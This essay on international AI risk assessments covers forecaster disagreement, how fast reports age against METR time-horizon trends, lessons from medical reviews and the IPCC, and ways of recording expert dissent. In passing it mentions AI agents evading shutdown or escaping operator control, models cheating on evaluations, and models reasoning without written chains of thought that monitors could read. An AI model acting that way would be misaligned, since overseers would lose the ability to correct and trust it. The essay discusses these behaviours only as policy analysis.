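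The two groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different starting assumptions. The sceptics expected the world to keep changing slowly, whereas the worried group pointed to the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. Findings due by 2030 are unlikely to settle which comparison suits AI better.

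The groups were too small and hand-picked to represent all experts, but they still provide good evidence that more hours of polite argument would not bring the two camps together. One sceptic's comment may be more useful to a government. This sceptic thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance. If many sceptics agree, an assessment could find more consensus by asking about policies than about probabilities.

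### Catastrophes that leave no score

Waiting for the outcome will not settle the disagreement about extinction either. Nobody could compare the forecasts after an extinction, and humanity's survival would only slightly favor the superforecasters. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 99.62% chance that AI would not wipe out humanity by 2100, and the AI experts gave 97%. If a reader in 2026 thinks the two groups are equally likely to be right, and AI has not wiped out humanity by 2100, Bayes' rule would raise the reader's confidence in the superforecasters from 50% to 50.7%.

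The way a question is asked can change the answers far more than that. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger describes asking members of the public how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. Their median answer was 2%. When the researchers showed the same people the known probabilities of several rare events, the median fell to one in 30 million. When a follow-up survey left out the lowest of these probabilities, several people chose the lowest one that remained, so the new answers may be no more accurate than the old ones.

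The researchers had not tried this on experts or superforecasters, whose answers may be steadier because they have thought about the subject or often use probabilities. Until someone does, a government should not base a cost-benefit calculation on the difference between 0.38% and 3%. Forecasters can at least practise on rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning, and organisers can learn which wording produces the most accurate answers. Doing well on these questions would show that a forecaster can handle small probabilities, but not that they understand AI.

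Written assessments are even harder to check, because they seldom make claims that anyone can score. For example, the International AI Safety Report's February judgment on loss of control included no probability and no event that would prove it wrong, so nobody could tell from the summer's breach whether it had been accurate. A forecast such as "there is a 10% chance that METR will report an AI agent evading shutdown outside a test by December 2026" would have been easy to score. The writers could add a dozen such forecasts in an annex in little time, and after a few editions governments could compare the report's accuracy with that of a forecasting panel.

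## How quickly assessments go out of date, and what haste costs

A finding can be accurate on the day experts agree on it and still mislead someone who reads it a year later. Faster processes reduce this problem, but they leave less time to catch mistakes. Simple arithmetic gives a first estimate of how quickly assessments go out of date. The best measurements of what is lost by rushing come from medicine, where researchers have compared quick and thorough reviews of the same questions.

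### A simple model of ageing

Suppose a report comes out L months after its evidence cut-off, and the next edition follows T months later. Its newest evidence is L months old on publication day and L + T months old just before the next edition replaces it. For someone who opens the report on a random day, the average age is:

L + T/2

If a measure of AI capability doubles every six months, evidence that is A months old understates it by a factor of 2^(A/6).

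| Process | Production lag | Cycle | Average age | Behind by | Range over the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly panel | 1 month | 1 month | 1.5 months | 1.2 | 1.1–1.3 |
| Annual report | 2 months | 12 months | 8 months | 2.5 | 1.3–5 |
| Long assessment | 12 months | 6.5 years | 51 months | about 360 | 4–33,000 |

The long assessment has roughly the IPCC's cycle. In December 2026, evidence 51 months old would predate ChatGPT.

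For an annual report, publishing more often helps more than writing faster. Halving the production lag to one month lowers the factor from 2.5 to 2.2, while adding a second edition each year lowers it to 1.8. The second edition takes more staff time, but neither edition needs a shorter review.

Six months is a reasonable round number for the doubling time. The usual measure is METR's time horizon, which Fox, a core writer of the International AI Safety Report, calls "a key reference" for that report in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites METR's estimates that the horizon at 50% success doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, but has doubled every 131 days since 2023. At the faster rate, the annual report is behind by a factor of 3.6. For 80% success, *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*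 (2026) gives a doubling time of 6.8 months.

These growth rates are more reliable than the individual horizons. METR times people on each task. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to allow for errors in those times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

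### Findings that age slowly

In the model, every finding goes out of date as quickly as a test score, but many findings about risk last much longer. The UN Panel's observation that companies largely design the safety tests for their own products could remain true for years, however capable the products become.

Medicine gives some idea of how long conclusions can last. *How Quickly Do Systematic Reviews Go Out of Date?* (2007), by Kaveh Shojania and colleagues, followed 100 medical reviews until important new evidence appeared. Half lasted at least 5.5 years, but 23% were out of date within two years and 7% were already out of date on the day they were published. If findings about AI risk lasted as long and expired at a steady rate, about 92% of those in the annual report would still hold at its average age, compared with about 59% for the long assessment. AI findings probably expire faster,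 but even the long assessment would be far more useful than a factor of 360 suggests.

Experts' broad expectations also seem to change slowly. Over nine months, LEAP's experts barely changed their view of how important AI will be by 2040. Over roughly the same period, the longest 50% time horizon METR had measured rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to at least 16 hours. The experts may have judged well the first time or been slow to revise their view.

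Some safety findings go out of date as quickly as test scores. Developers look for signs of trouble in a model's written reasoning, so it matters how much the model can do without writing any. Using data up to April 2026, one group of researchers estimated that models would manage half-hour tasks without written reasoning by the end of the decade. The same group's *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimated that an OpenAI model released later that year could probably manage tasks of 15 to 40 minutes. An assessment that relied on the earlier forecast to call written reasoning a dependable safeguard would have needed correcting within months.

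### The 2025 edition and o3

Writing on the first full International AI Safety Report ended on 5 December 2024. Fifteen days later, OpenAI announced early results from a new model, o3. The UK government published the report on 29 January 2025, 55 days after the writing ended, with a short note from Bengio at the front.

Bengio wrote that o3 significantly outperformed every earlier model on several of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning, and that it had achieved a breakthrough on one test that he and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach. He asked people to read the risk assessments "with the understanding that AI has gained capabilities since the report was written".

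The note was quick to write, and Bengio acknowledged in it that nothing yet confirmed or ruled out major new risks. But he discussed the possible effects on cyberattacks, biological weapons, jobs and loss of control only in general terms, so officials had to work out for themselves which judgments in a report of more than 200 pages had become doubtful. A list of the five or six judgments most affected by AI's improved programming and reasoning would have helped them more.

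The first edition also offers a check on the model. According to the model, capabilities in August 2025, eight months after the cut-off, should have been 2.5 times what the evidence in the report showed. In their October article, Bengio and colleagues cited a rise in the 50% time horizon from about 40 minutes in January to over two hours in August, at least a threefold increase. The estimate was a little low but close enough to be useful.

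Assuming a two-month lag for every text, the October Key Update, which covered capabilities, reduced the average age of the capability evidence from about eight months to five and a half over that year. The update was already slightly out of date when it appeared. The International AI Safety Report press release says that leading systems could complete over 60% of a set of real software problems, but that the figure had passed 70% since the team finalised the text.

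### What happened to the half-hour task

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that AI agents could reliably complete some half-hour programming tasks. This fits METR's 80% time horizons for leading models in the second half of 2025. For example, *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts (tdo, 2025), gives a horizon of 25 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.

On 8 May, METR published its figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Claude Mythos. Five months after the cut-off, the half-hour figure was too low by a factor of about six, while the model would have predicted a factor of 1.8. Measurement error could account for some of the difference. METR (2026) estimates that correcting for noise in the task lengths might raise 80% horizons by about 20%, and can't rule out a rise of 50%, but neither increase would close the gap.

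The later jump was also harder than the one in the report. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily after that. The jump from the previous year's figure of under ten minutes to half an hour therefore required little improvement, and the jump from half an hour to three hours required much more. A minister comparing the two multiples would have underestimated how much AI had improved since the report.

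METR then had trouble measuring further progress. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives the preview's 50% time horizon as at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR had tested the model in March, so the result was about two months old when it was published. METR warns on its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Mythos was the last model on that version of the chart.

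METR's next major update appeared on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For the six months in between, an official could know that the half-hour figure was badly out of date, but not by how much.

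However, the half-hour figure may have been too high for ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark trends with data OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives the best models an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September, while Naam's ratios imply only about 12 minutes on real research work at OpenAI and 9 at Google. The comparison is rough because Naam converts a different capability index into time horizons, and critics object that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible.

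Other evidence supports the same conclusion. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on actual tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. In METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. METR (2026) had warned in January that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision than for software tasks.

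The sentence about half-hour tasks is still true, since agents can do "some" of them and much longer ones. It misleads only readers who take it as an upper limit. Writing "at least half an hour on well-specified software tasks, as of December 2025" would have prevented most of the confusion.

### Seven months after the last Delphi round

Saeri and colleagues published their Delphi study seven months after its last round. If capabilities doubled every six months, they would have grown by a factor of 2.2 while the team analysed and wrote up the ratings. By December 2026, the factor would be about 4.5.

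The ranking of the 24 risks has probably changed less than the probabilities. Those probabilities cover the five years to late 2030, and more than a fifth of that period has passed. The experts also estimated them before METR measured Mythos and the breach at Hugging Face occurred. Some might now give a higher chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities, while others might be reassured that the companies stopped the breach.

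Much of this delay was avoidable. Ratings are already numbers when a round closes, so a team could publish the averages within days, label them provisional and release the full analysis later. This would weaken review only slightly, because reviewers mostly need time for the interpretation.

### What medicine has measured about haste

A full systematic review in medicine aims to find every study relevant to a question. Two people usually screen the studies separately, judge their quality and combine the results. Rohit Borah and colleagues (2017) found that reviews took an average of 67 weeks from registration to publication. Rapid reviews take weeks or a few months because reviewers search fewer databases, use one screener or skip other steps.

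Iain Marshall and colleagues tested such shortcuts in *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews* (2019). They took 2,512 systematic reviews from Cochrane, an international network, and recalculated the main results using only the studies each shortcut would have included. Searching only PubMed, a free database, changed the estimated effect of treatment by 20% or more in about one review in ten. Cruder shortcuts, such as using only the largest trial or leaving out older ones, usually changed the results more. Depending on the shortcut, between 6.5% and 38.6% of results gained or lost statistical significance.

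In a randomised trial by Gerald Gartlehner and colleagues (2020), people who screened studies alone missed 13% of the relevant ones, compared with 3% for pairs. A team writing an AI report in six months could easily have a second person check which studies to include.

How much of this error is acceptable depends on the decision. Gernot Wagner and colleagues (2017) asked 325 people who make health decisions or write guidelines how much risk of a wrong answer they would accept in return for a rapid review. The median was 10%. Searching only PubMed changed an effect estimate substantially at close to that rate, although a changed estimate doesn't always lead to a wrong decision.

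Direct comparisons of finished reviews are smaller but fairly reassuring. Amber Watt and colleagues (2008) compared rapid and full reviews of four medical procedures and found no large differences in their essential conclusions. However, the rapid reviews covered less, so someone with a question outside their scope would still have had to wait for the full review.

### Rapid and living reviews during Covid-19

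The COVID-19 pandemic forced reviewers to work at a speed closer to that of AI assessments. In April 2020, Cochrane published a rapid review of quarantine for the World Health Organization (WHO). It covered 29 studies, most of which modelled outbreaks instead of observing them. By September the team had updated the review to cover 51 studies and still concluded, with low certainty, that quarantine reduced infections and deaths. Governments had a usable answer within weeks and could judge from the low certainty rating how cautiously to treat it.

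Other teams wrote living reviews, which they revised as evidence arrived. Reed Siemieniuk and colleagues' living review of Covid-19 drugs, in the *BMJ*, covered 23 trials in July 2020 and 463 in a later version with evidence up to December 2021. WHO paired this work with a living guideline and changed its advice as results came in. In November 2020 it advised against giving remdesivir to hospital patients, but in 2022 it recommended the drug for some of them, a change that a doctor using a saved copy of the earlier version would have missed.

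Fast synthesis also spread a serious mistake. In 2021, several reviews reported that the antiparasitic drug ivermectin greatly reduced deaths from Covid-19. They included an Egyptian trial that reported a large effect but had not been reviewed by a journal. A preprint server had posted the trial's paper, and withdrew it that July after outside readers found signs of plagiarism and faulty data. When Andrew Hill and colleagues, who had written one of the favourable reviews, repeated their analysis without the suspect trials, the survival benefit disappeared.

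More time might not have helped the ivermectin reviewers, because the usual quality checks rely on what researchers choose to report about their trials. Critics of the reviews argued that reviewers should ask for individual patient data. Checking that data would slow a review down, but it addresses the problem better than another round of comments on the draft.

### How far this carries over to AI

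The medical percentages do not apply to AI assessments. Marshall and colleagues could recalculate results because the trials in a review measured the same kind of outcome, but an AI assessment combines benchmark scores, incident reports and surveys, which have no common unit. Nobody has made a similar comparison for AI reports.

Haste may do more harm in AI than in medicine. Marshall and colleagues found no sign that shortcuts pushed medical results in a particular direction. But AI developers publish test results on the day they release a model, while independent studies take weeks or months. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a single evaluation, partly because people must check whether the model cheated. A team that uses only what is available at the deadline will therefore rely more on companies' accounts of their own products.

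A slower team would also benefit from corrections published while it worked. On 3 March 2026, a month after the second International AI Safety Report came out, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its published time horizons.

Giving reviewers more time does not help when companies withhold the evidence they need. In early November 2026, METR published a study of how much AI speeds up AI development at Anthropic, but Naam complains that the company made METR redact the most compelling evidence. Reviewers could spend another year on that study without learning what the redacted passages contained.

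Researchers could measure fairly easily how much haste harms AI risk assessments by comparing the two Key Updates with the matching chapters of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which had wider review. They could list every judgment in the updates and count how many the writers later dropped, reversed or weakened, separating changes due to new evidence from those due to reviewers' objections. If reviewers' objections led to few changes, that would suggest the shorter updates had lost little through haste.

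### Four ways to stay current

Organisers can keep an assessment up to date in several ways, which make different demands on reviewers and readers.

| Method | Cost in review | Cost in readers' attention |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled updates | A new round each time, on fewer subjects | Low, because readers know when to look |
| Briefs after events | Reviewers needed at short notice, while facts are still emerging | Low at first, but rises with the number of incidents |
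| Living documents | Continuous checking of small changes | High, because readers must find out what changed |
| Conditional findings | Heavy at the start, because the event has not happened | Low, if someone else tracks the condition |

Scheduled updates are the easiest to organise, since reviewers can reserve time for them. Mila says it publishes the Key Updates because changes happen within months and "sometimes weeks", so even a six-monthly schedule will miss some. The UN Panel can respond sooner with thematic briefs, but only if someone notices an event. A steady rise in time horizons without a dramatic incident might never prompt a brief.

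Living documents can include the newest evidence, but they need permanent staff. METR logged 17 dated changes to its time-horizon page between March 2025 and May 2026, including a correction of its own mistake, but its test tasks then became too easy for the best models. Organisers should print a date after which nobody should rely on the text without checking for a newer version. They should also keep numbered versions, or two delegations could quote different texts in the same meeting.

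Experts can avoid part of the problem by writing conditional findings, which describe what they think would follow if AI reached a capability, without judging whether it has. A hypothetical finding might read, "If an AI agent can complete day-long hacking tasks 80% of the time, then a small criminal group could attack hundreds of companies at once." Better models don't make this sentence obsolete, and evaluators can report when the condition holds. Many companies' safety policies already include similar "if-then" commitments to adopt particular safeguards once a model reaches a given capability. A conditional finding would describe only the consequence, so the experts would not be recommending policy.

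The condition must be precise. "Day-long tasks" could refer to METR's benchmark or to the work of OpenAI's staff, and the two would give very different dates. The experts would need to name the test, the success rate and the organisation that measures it, and to choose a replacement in case the test becomes too easy. The experts also have less evidence about the consequence before the event than they would afterwards, so reviewers should spend most of their time on the "then" part.

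An annual report would probably work best as a set of conditional findings that reviewers examine thoroughly once a year, plus a one-page table of current measurements that staff update every month. The measurements would then be about six weeks old on average, and an official would have only one new page a month to read.

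## What to do with experts who disagree

An up-to-date report can still mislead a minister if it doesn't show that its authors disagree, because its findings will look firmer than they are. But printing every objection can make a firm finding look doubtful, which helps anyone who wants to delay action. To weigh these two risks, it helps to ask why expert agreement should persuade anyone.

### Why agreement counts as evidence

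The usual argument has three premises:

1. Each expert is competent, meaning more likely to be right than wrong on the question.
2. The experts rely on evidence that is at least partly independent.
3. Neither pressure on the experts nor the way organisers chose them explains their agreement.

If all three hold, the agreed finding is probably true. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if 11 experts each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 75% of the time. With 101 such experts, the figure rises to 98%. But if each of the 101 has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right just 2% of the time. The philosopher Boaz Miller notes in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent* that it is unclear how anyone could tell whether a real group meets the theorem's conditions.

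In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, Miller suggests asking what best explains the experts' agreement. He thinks shared knowledge is the best explanation if the experts use the same terms and standards of evidence, if different kinds of evidence point the same way, and if the experts come from varied backgrounds. To show why variety matters, he imagines a consensus that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer. Studies of populations, living organisms and cells all support it, but tobacco companies paid for every study, so their funding could explain the agreement even though the evidence looks varied. AI assessments face a milder version of this problem because developers design many of the safety tests.

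Another philosopher, Jacob Stegenga, replies that strict rules for weighing evidence can do the same job as diversity among experts, and that too much diversity may loosen those rules. Relying on such rules may work in medicine, but AI policy still lacks them, so for now the diversity of the experts matters more.

### What deadlines and negotiations do to the argument

A deadline mainly weakens the second premise. Writers who have six months to finish a report tend to rely on the same few sources, often company documents, so their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests. A deadline can also weaken the first premise if experts have to approve chapters outside their own field, as members of the UN Panel did.

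Long negotiation mainly weakens the third premise. Beatty points out in *Consensus* that at the IPCC, consensus means "no one openly objecting", which leaves out much of what individuals think. A delegate may stay silent because a sentence is true, or because another government has just given way on a different sentence.

Negotiation can also make agreement more convincing. If a major oil exporter accepts a finding about the dangers of warming, self-interest is an unlikely explanation. Findings that remain after a long negotiation are therefore fairly trustworthy, but readers can conclude little from a finding's absence.

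Experts sometimes hide disagreement even when no deadlines or diplomats are involved. Miller describes a 1956 US National Academy of Sciences report on atomic radiation, which John Beatty had studied. The geneticists who drafted it disagreed about safe levels of radiation but presented a united front. They worried that physicists would otherwise claim expertise on the subject, and they thought the public could not cope with uncertainty. Scientists who worry about AI could easily reason the same way about technology companies.

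Some philosophers doubt that experts should aim for consensus. Miriam Solomon argues that a consensus is justified only in the rare case where one theory has all the empirical successes. She also criticises conferences where medical experts meet to agree on a statement, arguing that the statement is premature if the evidence is insufficient and redundant if the evidence is already clear. Laszlo Kosolosky and Jeroen Van Bouwel reply that such meetings can answer questions between science and policy that ordinary research does not address. Most questions in an AI assessment are of that kind, so the assessments can still be useful, but Solomon's argument is a good reason not to force agreement where the evidence is thin.

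Beatty and Alfred Moore propose a compromise in which the experts need only agree that their deliberation was adequate and that the result can stand as the group's view. Individuals remain free to dissent from it. Like Cooke's "rational consensus", this is mainly agreement on a procedure. Beatty and Moore also think good deliberation needs people who really hold the minority view, so an organiser who invites only moderates may get an easy agreement that has hardly been tested.

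### How each process records disagreement

The International AI Safety Report began with a formal procedure for handling disagreement, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). The Chair tries to reach consensus among the experts nominated by governments and international bodies, and decides the content if they cannot agree. Nominees who still disagree with the near-final text can have their views noted in footnotes or an appendix. The rules do not mention a similar option for the writers or senior advisers.

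One of the 32 nominees, Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland, used it in the interim report of May 2024. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) records two notes from him under the heading "Differing views". He found the general tone "excessively negative" and feared that readers would think the outlook bleak whatever anyone did, which could weaken the report's influence on policymakers. He also asked for more on education, the information ecosystem and democracy, and called the lack of human rights assessments a significant omission. According to Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025), he saw himself as a conduit for Ireland's AI experts, so the notes may reflect more than one person's opinion.

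Neither note disputes a particular scientific finding. The interim report covers scientific disagreements in the main text, but without naming the experts on each side or counting them. For example, some experts thought a slowdown in AI progress was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. Bengio and his co-authors explain that people often disagree about risk because they have different expectations about how society will respond and how fast AI will progress. This explanation helps a minister more than just knowing that experts disagree, though a rough count of each side would have helped too.

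The contents pages of the 2025 and 2026 editions list no section on differing views, although the UK government still says that contributors' dissent can be noted. Some of the 2026 edition's contributors do disagree about AI. Sayash Kapoor, a member of the writing group, and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, are well-known sceptics of claims about extreme risk. Their involvement makes it less likely that the writers all shared one outlook. But Bengio and colleagues say only that the text does not necessarily represent any individual's views, so a reader cannot tell which passages Kapoor and Narayanan would have written differently.

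Members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI affirm their "broad, but not unilateral [presumably unanimous], agreement" with their July report. If five of the 40 members rejected a finding, readers would not know which finding or why. Tucker and colleagues object that the report plays down disagreements, although the Panel's mandate is to document them as well as consensus. This is partly unfair, since the report compares conflicting studies and lists questions the Panel cannot answer. But it does not list the questions that members answer in opposite ways.

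ECNL (2025), a European civil society organisation, wanted the Panel to avoid focusing on consensus and to weigh the evidence by several methods. Morse and colleagues suggested that the Panel adopt a norm of including all credible positions. Their design would also let companies and civil society groups add footnotes through two advisory councils, but only if the council concerned was unanimous, so one company could block a footnote that all the others wanted.

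The IPCC's calibrated language lets authors report low agreement in the literature, and its rules allow governments to have differing views recorded, but neither shows how many authors doubt a particular sentence. A minority statement, like a dissenting opinion in a court judgment, would show more of the disagreement. Dang (2023) argues in *Minority Reports* that scientists without a consensus should not simply report the majority view, because doing so can obscure the evidence and reasoning behind that view. For example, five experts may support the same sentence for incompatible reasons.

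Delphi and forecasting panels can show the most about disagreement among experts, because each expert answers separately. Their organisers often lose this advantage by reporting only one number.

### Ten experts at 1% and ten at 30%

Suppose ten experts put the chance of a disaster at 1% and ten put it at 30%. The mean is 15.5%. Another common method averages the odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen. A 1% chance gives odds of 1/99, and a 30% chance gives 3/7. With equal groups, the geometric mean is the square root of their product:

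√(1/99 × 3/7) = √(1/231) ≈ 0.066

Converting back gives 0.066/1.066, or about 6%. No expert holds either view.

| Summary | Result | What the policymaker loses |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 15.5% | Half the experts think the risk is about 15 times smaller |
| Geometric mean of odds | 6% | Half the experts think it is about five times larger |
| Median | Anything from 1% to 30% | One more expert in either group would decide it |
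| Range | 1–30% | Nobody is in the middle |
| All the answers | Ten at 1%, ten at 30% | A single number for a cost-benefit calculation |

The mean is the right probability for someone who thinks each group is equally likely to be correct, but differences between small probabilities barely change it. If the cautious group said 0.01% instead of 1%, the mean would fall only to 15%, while the odds method would give 0.65%. A single expert who answered zero would make the odds method's result zero, no matter how many colleagues disagreed.

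The odds method has the advantage of giving the same estimate whether the organisers pool before or after the experts update on new evidence. Suppose the experts learn something that is four times as likely if the disaster is coming as if it is not. Updating multiplies the odds by four, and the pooled estimate rises to 21% in either order. With the mean, the organisers get 42% if they pool first and 34% if the experts update first.

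The choice of method can decide policy. For example, a safeguard that costs $5 billion and would prevent a $50 billion loss would be worth buying if the risk were above 10%. Using the same 20 people's estimates, a government that took the mean would buy it, but one that used the odds method would not.

Either number also leaves out the value of finding out which group is right. Suppose the government considers both equally likely to be right. Buying the safeguard now costs $5 billion. If a study could first identify the right group, the government would buy the safeguard only if the 30% group was right, and otherwise accept an expected loss of $0.5 billion. Its average cost would be $2.75 billion, so the study would be worth up to $2.25 billion, provided the disaster did not happen before the study was finished. If all 20 experts had said 15.5%, there would be no dispute for the study to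 settle.

Organisers should publish the individual answers and, where the experts form clear groups, each group's main reason. They can also include a pooled number for officials who need one. The two groups in the persuasion tournament remained far apart after months of debate, so experts assessing AI risk could realistically split in the same way.

### The ice sheets in the 2007 sea-level projections

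When experts agree on a range by leaving out the part they disagree about, the result can mislead readers. In 2001, the IPCC projected that the sea would rise 9 to 88 centimetres by 2100. Its 2007 report gave a range of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, but left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica because scientists could not yet model it well. A reader who compared the two upper figures could easily have thought the danger had shrunk.

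Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) argued in *The Limits of Consensus* that the emphasis on consensus drew attention to expected outcomes, and that the numbers for those outcomes then became "anchored" in policymakers' minds. They thought that now the basic science was established, it was more important for governments to have a full exploration of uncertainty, including extreme possibilities that a consensus might leave out. IEEE Spectrum's interview with Michael Oppenheimer, *Climate Scientist Questions Consensus Process*, adds that the IPCC sometimes omits hotly debated items to get its main points across.

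A letter to *Science*, summarised in India Environment Portal's *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), accused Oppenheimer and colleagues of several misleading statements, including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the risk. The IPCC had disclosed the omission, saying in its summary that faster ice flow might add 10 to 20 centimetres to the upper figures and that larger values could not be excluded. But it put this in the text, while the table gave a range without it, and a number from a table is easier to repeat.

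The selection of experts may also have mattered. *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (Curry, 2012) reproduces the abstract of an interview study by Jessica O'Reilly, Naomi Oreskes and Oppenheimer of how the earlier consensus on the West Antarctic ice sheet broke down. They attribute the change partly to new evidence and partly to how the IPCC chose its authors and how those authors worked together.

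The IPCC later found a better solution. In 2021, it gave a likely range for sea-level rise and separately warned, with low confidence, that a rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out if emissions were very high. Experts who can't agree on how likely an outcome is may still agree that it is possible. AI assessors could use the same format for loss of control, but they should describe a specific way it could happen, since almost nothing can be ruled out completely.

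### Do assessments err towards "least drama"?

Keynyn Brysse and colleagues (2013) claim that the sea-level case is part of a pattern. They argue that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama" because scientific norms favor restraint and moderation, and an alarming prediction seems to violate them. Hansen (2007), a climate scientist, gives the example of John Mercer, who warned in 1978 that the West Antarctic ice sheet might disintegrate. Hansen recalls that scientists who called Mercer alarmist seemed more authoritative, even though it was not obvious who was right, and he believes that those who urged caution did better at getting research funding.

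Later projections of sea level fit the claim. Abraham (2013), in *Experts say the IPCC underestimated future sea level rise*, cites a study and the IPCC's own revisions as evidence that the IPCC's earlier figures were too low. But Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that the IPCC has sometimes predicted too much change, and the glacier error of 2007 was dramatic. Temperature projections also show no general bias towards caution. Hausfather and colleagues (2020) compared 17 past projections with observed warming and found that ten were consistent with it, or 14 after correcting for differences in emissions and other influences on the climate.

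The claim is therefore plausible for poorly understood extremes, but weak as a rule about all assessments. It also may not apply to AI. Forecasters have underestimated AI capabilities, which looks similar, but forecasting what AI can do is different from judging harm. Self-selection, already a problem for the Delphi study, could also push assessments the other way. The only dissenter named in the interim report complained that it was too dramatic. Readers can't correct for a bias without knowing its direction, so publishing the spread of views is safer than adjusting the average.

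### When dissent becomes an excuse

Publishing disagreement can encourage policymakers to delay. After the interim report came out, Computer Weekly ran the headline *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety*. The headline was accurate, but a minister who read nothing else might have decided to wait until the experts agreed.

Readers can misjudge how much experts agree even when they are told how many are on each side. In experiments by the psychologist Derek Koehler (2016), all participants saw how many experts on a panel favoured each side of an issue, and some also read comments from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments perceived less agreement among the experts than those who saw only the numbers, and were worse at telling issues with a strong consensus from issues without one.

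Some dissenters want that result. Oreskes and Erik Conway have documented how politically motivated outsiders manufactured controversy about climate science. Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner give four conditions that together make a dissent harmful: wrongly rejecting the finding would have severe consequences, the dissenting research breaks accepted standards, it protects producers from risk at the public's expense, and the two kinds of risk fall largely on different people. A company-funded paper that used a flawed test to dismiss a serious danger would meet all four.

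These conditions are harder to apply to AI, because AI evaluation has few accepted standards that a dissenter could violate. The conditions also cover only dissent that favours producers. A campaigner who exaggerates a danger on poor evidence can mislead a government too, and an assessment should not give that view extra space just because it sounds cautious.

Suppressing dissent would not remove the excuse for delay, because a single objector can still stop a government that expects unanimity. Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann argue that demanding a united front before acting sets too high a standard for science and may silence legitimate critics. Officials already act on divided advice in other fields, and assessors can remind them of this by stating how certain a finding is without implying that action requires certainty.

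### Which dissents deserve space

A dissent should appear beside the finding it disputes if it meets these conditions:

- It challenges a specific finding, using the same definitions as the majority.
- It rests on evidence or reasoning that other experts can check, and meets the standards they apply to their own.
- A government might act differently if the dissenters were right.
- The dissenters disclose their interests and say what evidence would change their minds.

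A report should include a dissent regardless of how many experts share it, since one person may have noticed a mistake that everyone else missed. It should also state the number of dissenters so that readers do not mistake one expert for half the panel.

Seoighe's complaint about tone would fail the first condition, though it was useful advice to an editor. His point about human rights comes closer to meeting the conditions, because anyone could check what the interim report had left out and a government might have acted on the missing material. The UN Panel has since given human rights, information and democracy their own section.

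The February 2026 judgment on loss of control could have recorded dissent in three sentences, as in this example with invented numbers: "Of 33 writers, 27 judged that current systems lack the necessary capabilities. Six thought that AI agents could already escape their operators' control in poorly secured networks. Tests in realistic networks would help settle the question." After that summer's breach at Hugging Face, officials would then have known which experts' reasoning to look at again.

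## Which assessments governments trust and use

Officials rarely say what changed their minds, so anyone judging an assessment's influence has to infer it from documents and behaviour. It helps to separate four levels of uptake, because each needs different evidence and could occur for different reasons even if the assessment had no influence.

| Level | Evidence that would show it | What else could explain it |
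|---|---|---|
| Citation | A government document names the assessment | Officials wanted support for a decision they had already made |
| Framing | Officials adopt its terms or its account of the problem | Both texts drew on an earlier source, or on the same person |
| Rule | Drafts of a law change after publication, and the drafters give the assessment as a reason | Legislators had planned the change anyway |
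| Conduct | Companies or agencies start doing something new | They had already begun voluntarily |

### From the first Safety Report to a California law

The clearest example of an assessment informing policy advice comes from California. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most powerful AI models, and asked three academic and policy leaders for advice on what to do instead. In the resulting study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani, Singer and colleagues say they "build directly upon" the first full International AI Safety Report. They took from it a summary of what AI could do, three categories of risk and the evidence dilemma. They used the dilemma to frame part of their argument for policies that produce evidence, such as public disclosure by developers, access for outside researchers and incident reporting.

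A new bill, SB 53, followed the California group's report. It "seeks to implement the report's recommendations", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025). The bill became law on 29 September 2025, eight months after the first full Safety Report came out. The largest developers must now publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

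In its findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature credits the California group but does not name the Safety Report. In one finding, however, it warns of AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Bommasani and colleagues had listed the same three dangers in the same order when summarising the Safety Report.

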